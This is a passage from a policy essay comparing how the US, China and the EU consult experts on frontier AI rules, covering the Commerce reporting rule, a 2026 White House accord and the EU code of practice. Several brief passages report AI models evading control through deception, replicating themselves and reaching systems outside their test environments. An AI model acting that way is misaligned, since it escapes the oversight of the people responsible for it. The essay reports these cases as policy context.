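It also has large exceptions. Agencies can skip the proposal for military and foreign affairs, for nonbinding policy statements, and when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. In 2012 the GAO found that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without proposing them first. The second Trump administration has made new regulations harder to issue. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) reports that deregulation was a central aim in 2025, pursued most directly through procedural constraints on agencies' output.

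### A reporting rule for frontier developers

The most relevant AI proposal to enter this procedure came from the Commerce Department. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order in which he directed the department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their work. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and gave the public 30 days to comment.

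The proposal covered two activities:

- training any AI model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations;
- acquiring or building a computing cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

A cluster at the second threshold, running constantly at its theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, would reach the first threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, and at 40% the same run would take about 29 days.

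A covered company would have notified the bureau every quarter of its current activities and its plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions for the company to answer within 30 days. The company would have had to describe its security measures, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and report the results of its red-teaming. The bureau was interested in tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, or replicate itself. It also defined the models it was concerned about partly by their potential to evade human control through deception.

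American officials proposed requiring reports on some of the dangers that TC260 had removed from its draft chatbot standard four months earlier. The public would have learned little from those reports because the bureau promised to keep them confidential. In that respect, the scheme resembled China's algorithm registry.

The public entered this process late too. The bureau welcomed comments on everything, but noted that Biden's order had already set much of what companies had to report. It asked in particular how often companies should report, how the bureau should store their data, and where to set the thresholds. It had also sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, nearly eight months before it proposed the rule.

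The docket for the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule records who commented and what they asked for. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports because it feared that quarterly ones would be a burden. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing power as a threshold. Two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (2024) and SIIA (2024), also commented.

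The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on severe AI risks, wanted a stronger rule. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) asked the bureau to collect more information about red-teaming and safety practices, give workers at AI companies a confidential way to report problems, and set up a registry of chips.

The bureau's own figures suggest that the Chamber's complaint was overstated. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, all of them rich, and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly a sixth of one employee's working year. The estimate may have been too low, but the real burden would have had to be many times higher than that to matter to a company that could afford such a training run.

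None of these commenters got an answer. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024. In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the presidency and revoked Biden's order, and no final rule followed. An agency has to answer comments only when it issues a final rule, so the bureau never had to say whether it agreed with the Chamber or the Future of Life Institute. It does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal.

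The docket is still useful because anyone who wants to revive the idea can read the objections, and historians can see which groups made them. Nobody can do this for the CAC's 2023 rule on generative AI. But the legal protections that make American commenters more powerful than Chinese ones had no effect on the American rule, because the president could remove its basis before those protections applied.

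### Whose comments change rules

American agencies publish the comments they receive, so researchers can measure who benefits. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) covers more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Businesses sent more than half of the comments. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but there was no similar effect for other commenters.

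*Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process*, an earlier study by Marissa Martino Golden (1998), examined eleven rules from three agencies. It found that businesses dominated the comments on most of the rules but did not have undue influence on the results. Agencies were more likely to change a rule when commenters agreed with each other. Eleven rules are too few to settle whether businesses have a general advantage, and the larger study is better evidence that they do.

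That advantage starts before the public sees a proposal. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent about 81% of the comments. Before the EPA published its proposals, industry also had roughly 170 times as many recorded informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. An environmental group that waited for the formal comment period responded to a text that companies had already discussed with officials at length. A Chinese scholar who emails the CAC about a draft is in much the same position.

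Pressure may not be the only reason businesses win in these studies. Companies have data on costs and engineering that an agency needs, and an agency that ignores a sound technical objection risks losing in court. Officials may also propose a stricter rule than they expect to keep because they know companies will object. None of the three studies covers AI, where a few developers hold most of the relevant information. These developers could well have a larger advantage than a chemical company whose emissions outsiders can measure.

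Another weakness of open participation is that agencies may not know who is commenting. In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on internet access. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Because agencies don't decide by counting comments, the fake ones may not have changed the rule, but they made genuine ones harder to find.

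### How the US makes most of its frontier AI policy

Few of the main American measures on frontier AI have gone through notice-and-comment. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued its largest binding rule on AI exports, the AI Diffusion Rule, as an "interim final rule", which could take effect without a prior proposal. The rule controlled exports of advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department announced on 13 May that it was dropping the rule, two days before companies had to meet some of its requirements. The department told officials not to enforce the rule and promised to publish the formal notice later.

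American officials, like Chinese ones, can decide among themselves whether an AI rule goes ahead. The department was drafting another chip rule, which would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but the draft never reached the public stage. In March 2026 a government website showed that the department had withdrawn it after a review by other agencies. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) notes that the website gave no explanation.

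Executive orders give outsiders even less of a formal role. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a series of them, including one from December 2025 that directed agencies to challenge state AI regulations. The most important for frontier models came on 2 June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains how it works. Agencies set up a classified test of a model's abilities, and the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this provision to create a licensing system.

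The order changed considerably in private. Trump pulled an earlier version on 21 May, reportedly because he feared that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. That version would have asked for access up to 90 days before release. The White House cut this period by two thirds in less than two weeks, and no docket shows who persuaded it to do so. The Interim Measures present the same evidence problem, but it is slightly worse here because the White House did not officially publish the earlier draft.

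Government testing of frontier models also rests on voluntary agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate their advanced models. Asia Society describes CAISI as the government's largest source of expertise in this work, but CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. It is also politically weak. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because he had once worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

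US officials can also issue binding orders without a public rulemaking. In 2026 they used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable 5, because foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards. The order applied only to that model. A researcher who wanted to influence it would have needed access to the officials involved, as researchers do in China.

Companies write the most detailed safety policies themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework describing the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. They often consult outside researchers, but they can revise these documents without asking the public or giving reasons that a court would review.

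State laws are the main exception to this reliance on promises. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The law drew on a report by a group of academics led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group published a draft for comment before finishing the report. This is a clearer case of public expert influence than anything in federal AI policy, but each developer still writes its own framework.

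### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later statements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

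- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

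The demand about hacking was a response to tests, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. In this respect, American policy was as reactive as China's.

The accord created no legal duties, though its text allows for later laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered it only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself.

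A task force is now setting deadlines for carrying out the accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. On 3 December its members met the signatories and agreed on dates, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will put controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to adopt minimum internal standards, and their boards' independent committees will "aim" to meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) focuses mainly on the outside auditors.

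These audits would go further than the Chinese commitments of 2024, under which companies describe their own practices to CAICT. But the companies hire the auditors, and the reports go to the companies' own boards. Mascellino does not mention any duty to publish the reports or any finding that would block a release. If an auditor found that a model could break out of its test environment and the board decided to release it anyway, nothing in the accord would let the government intervene.

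Officials think other laws will fill this gap. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force, and other officials believe audits and reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. That is partly right, because a company that lies to its investors about an audit could face heavy penalties. But securities law mainly protects investors, so it would not require a company to fix a dangerous weakness that the company had disclosed to them.

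Kupor also argues that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately. Several Chinese experts have made nearly the same argument against a unified AI law. The task force has 120 days to produce recommendations, and Kupor planned to begin by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. The task force is in close contact with AI companies. Curi does not mention a public docket or a role for independent safety researchers, though Kupor may consult some of them.

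### How the EU wrote its code of practice

From August 2025, the EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show this another way. TC260's standard for generative AI plays much the same role under the Interim Measures.

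The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups:

| Working group | Chair or co-chairs |
|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, computer scientist; Alexander Peukert, law professor |
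| Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald, AI researcher |
| Technical measures against systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist |
| Companies' internal risk management | Marietje Schaake, technology policy scholar and former member of the European Parliament |

The chairs wrote the text. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected written comments and held meetings after each one. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text appeared about ten weeks late, on 10 July. The Commission then said the text drew on input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

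The final code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer normally has to get an independent evaluation and must report serious incidents. It must also decide in advance what level of risk it would accept, and must not go ahead if the model exceeds that level. The Chinese commitments of 2024 set no such condition for stopping a release.

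Both sides complained about the process. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that it favoured large technology companies. Model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, whereas most other participants had to make their points in crowded online meetings and in writing. The Commission had openly planned these workshops, on the grounds that developers would have to follow the code. The chairs needed to know what developers could do, but the private workshops also gave developers a good opportunity to argue for weaker rules.

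Changes to the list of risks partly supported the critics' argument. Every developer of the most capable models originally had to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the March draft moved it to a list of further risks to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. Companies may not have caused the change, since some experts thought the code should concentrate on dangers specific to the most capable models. The public saw no further draft in the four months before the final text, when companies and governments had strong reasons to keep lobbying.

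Industry did not get everything it wanted. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the full code. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

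### The systems side by side

The table compares a binding Chinese rule, the two American routes and the European code. For China, it describes the CAC's usual practice and uses the Interim Measures to illustrate speed.

| | China: CAC rule | US: notice-and-comment | US: 2026 accord | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may speak** | Anyone, once a draft is public; invited advisers before that | Anyone, once a proposal is public; well-connected groups before that | Officials, six companies and whomever they consult | About 1,000 participants; developers also met the chairs separately |
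| **When experts enter** | Before the first draft, by invitation | Often informally before the proposal, then in the docket | No open stage | From the start, as named chairs |
| **What is published** | Draft and final text | Proposal, comments, final rule and explanation | The accord and brief statements on progress | Three drafts and the final text |
| **Are reasons owed?** | Not to the public | Yes, to significant comments on a final rule | No | Not to individual commenters |
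| **Remedy** | No court challenge to the rule; anyone can request a State Council review | A court can strike the rule down | None in the accord | A company can decline to sign and can challenge a fine in court |
| **Speed** | Three months from draft to final text | Reporting rule unfinished after four months, then abandoned | First deadlines three months after signing | Just over nine months from first meeting to final text |

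Of the four, notice-and-comment protects outsiders most and the accord protects them least. Comparing American law with Chinese practice would therefore make the United States look far more open on frontier AI than it is. An American safety researcher is entitled to an answer only if an agency finishes a regulation, and the Commerce Department did not finish the most relevant one. Under the accord, the researcher has fewer formal opportunities for input than a Chinese commenter on a CAC draft, who at least sees the text before it is final.

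American researchers have advantages outside the formal procedure. They can publish harsh criticism of the government, sue it, lobby members of Congress and help state legislators write bills. Journalists can report a leaked draft. These freedoms probably matter more than the comment period when the government makes policy by executive order. Chinese experts can also criticise draft rules, as several did in 2023, but only within limits the party sets.

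Of the four processes, Europe's is the easiest for studying expert influence, because the public knew who was drafting which part. But readers cannot tell from the published drafts whether Bengio's group changed a clause because of its own judgement, a developer's workshop or a comment from a university, and the Commission did not have to give participants individual explanations.

Early access to drafting matters in every system, and businesses everywhere have the staff and technical information to use it, so China's closed drafting is not the only reason that companies do well there. A public record lets other people measure this advantage and object to it, although it does not remove it.

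Speed is an advantage of the Chinese system, though it has drawbacks. The CAC finished its generative AI rule in a fifth of the time between Biden's order and the end of the Commerce Department's reporting rule. However, it had to drop requirements that engineers could have told it were impossible to meet. Although court review in the United States makes such mistakes easier to catch, it slows agencies so much that an election can come before they finish a rule. The European experts partly avoided both problems by working to a legal deadline and publishing several drafts, but they could do so only because the EU had already passed a law.

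The American accord may eventually lead to formal regulation. Kupor has suggested that different federal agencies might each regulate part of AI. Most of them would have to propose any binding rules and respond to public comments before issuing them. By then, the six signatories would have been meeting regularly under the accord to develop their own standards. An agency with little technical expertise would probably start from those standards, much as the CAC could draw on AIIA's work.
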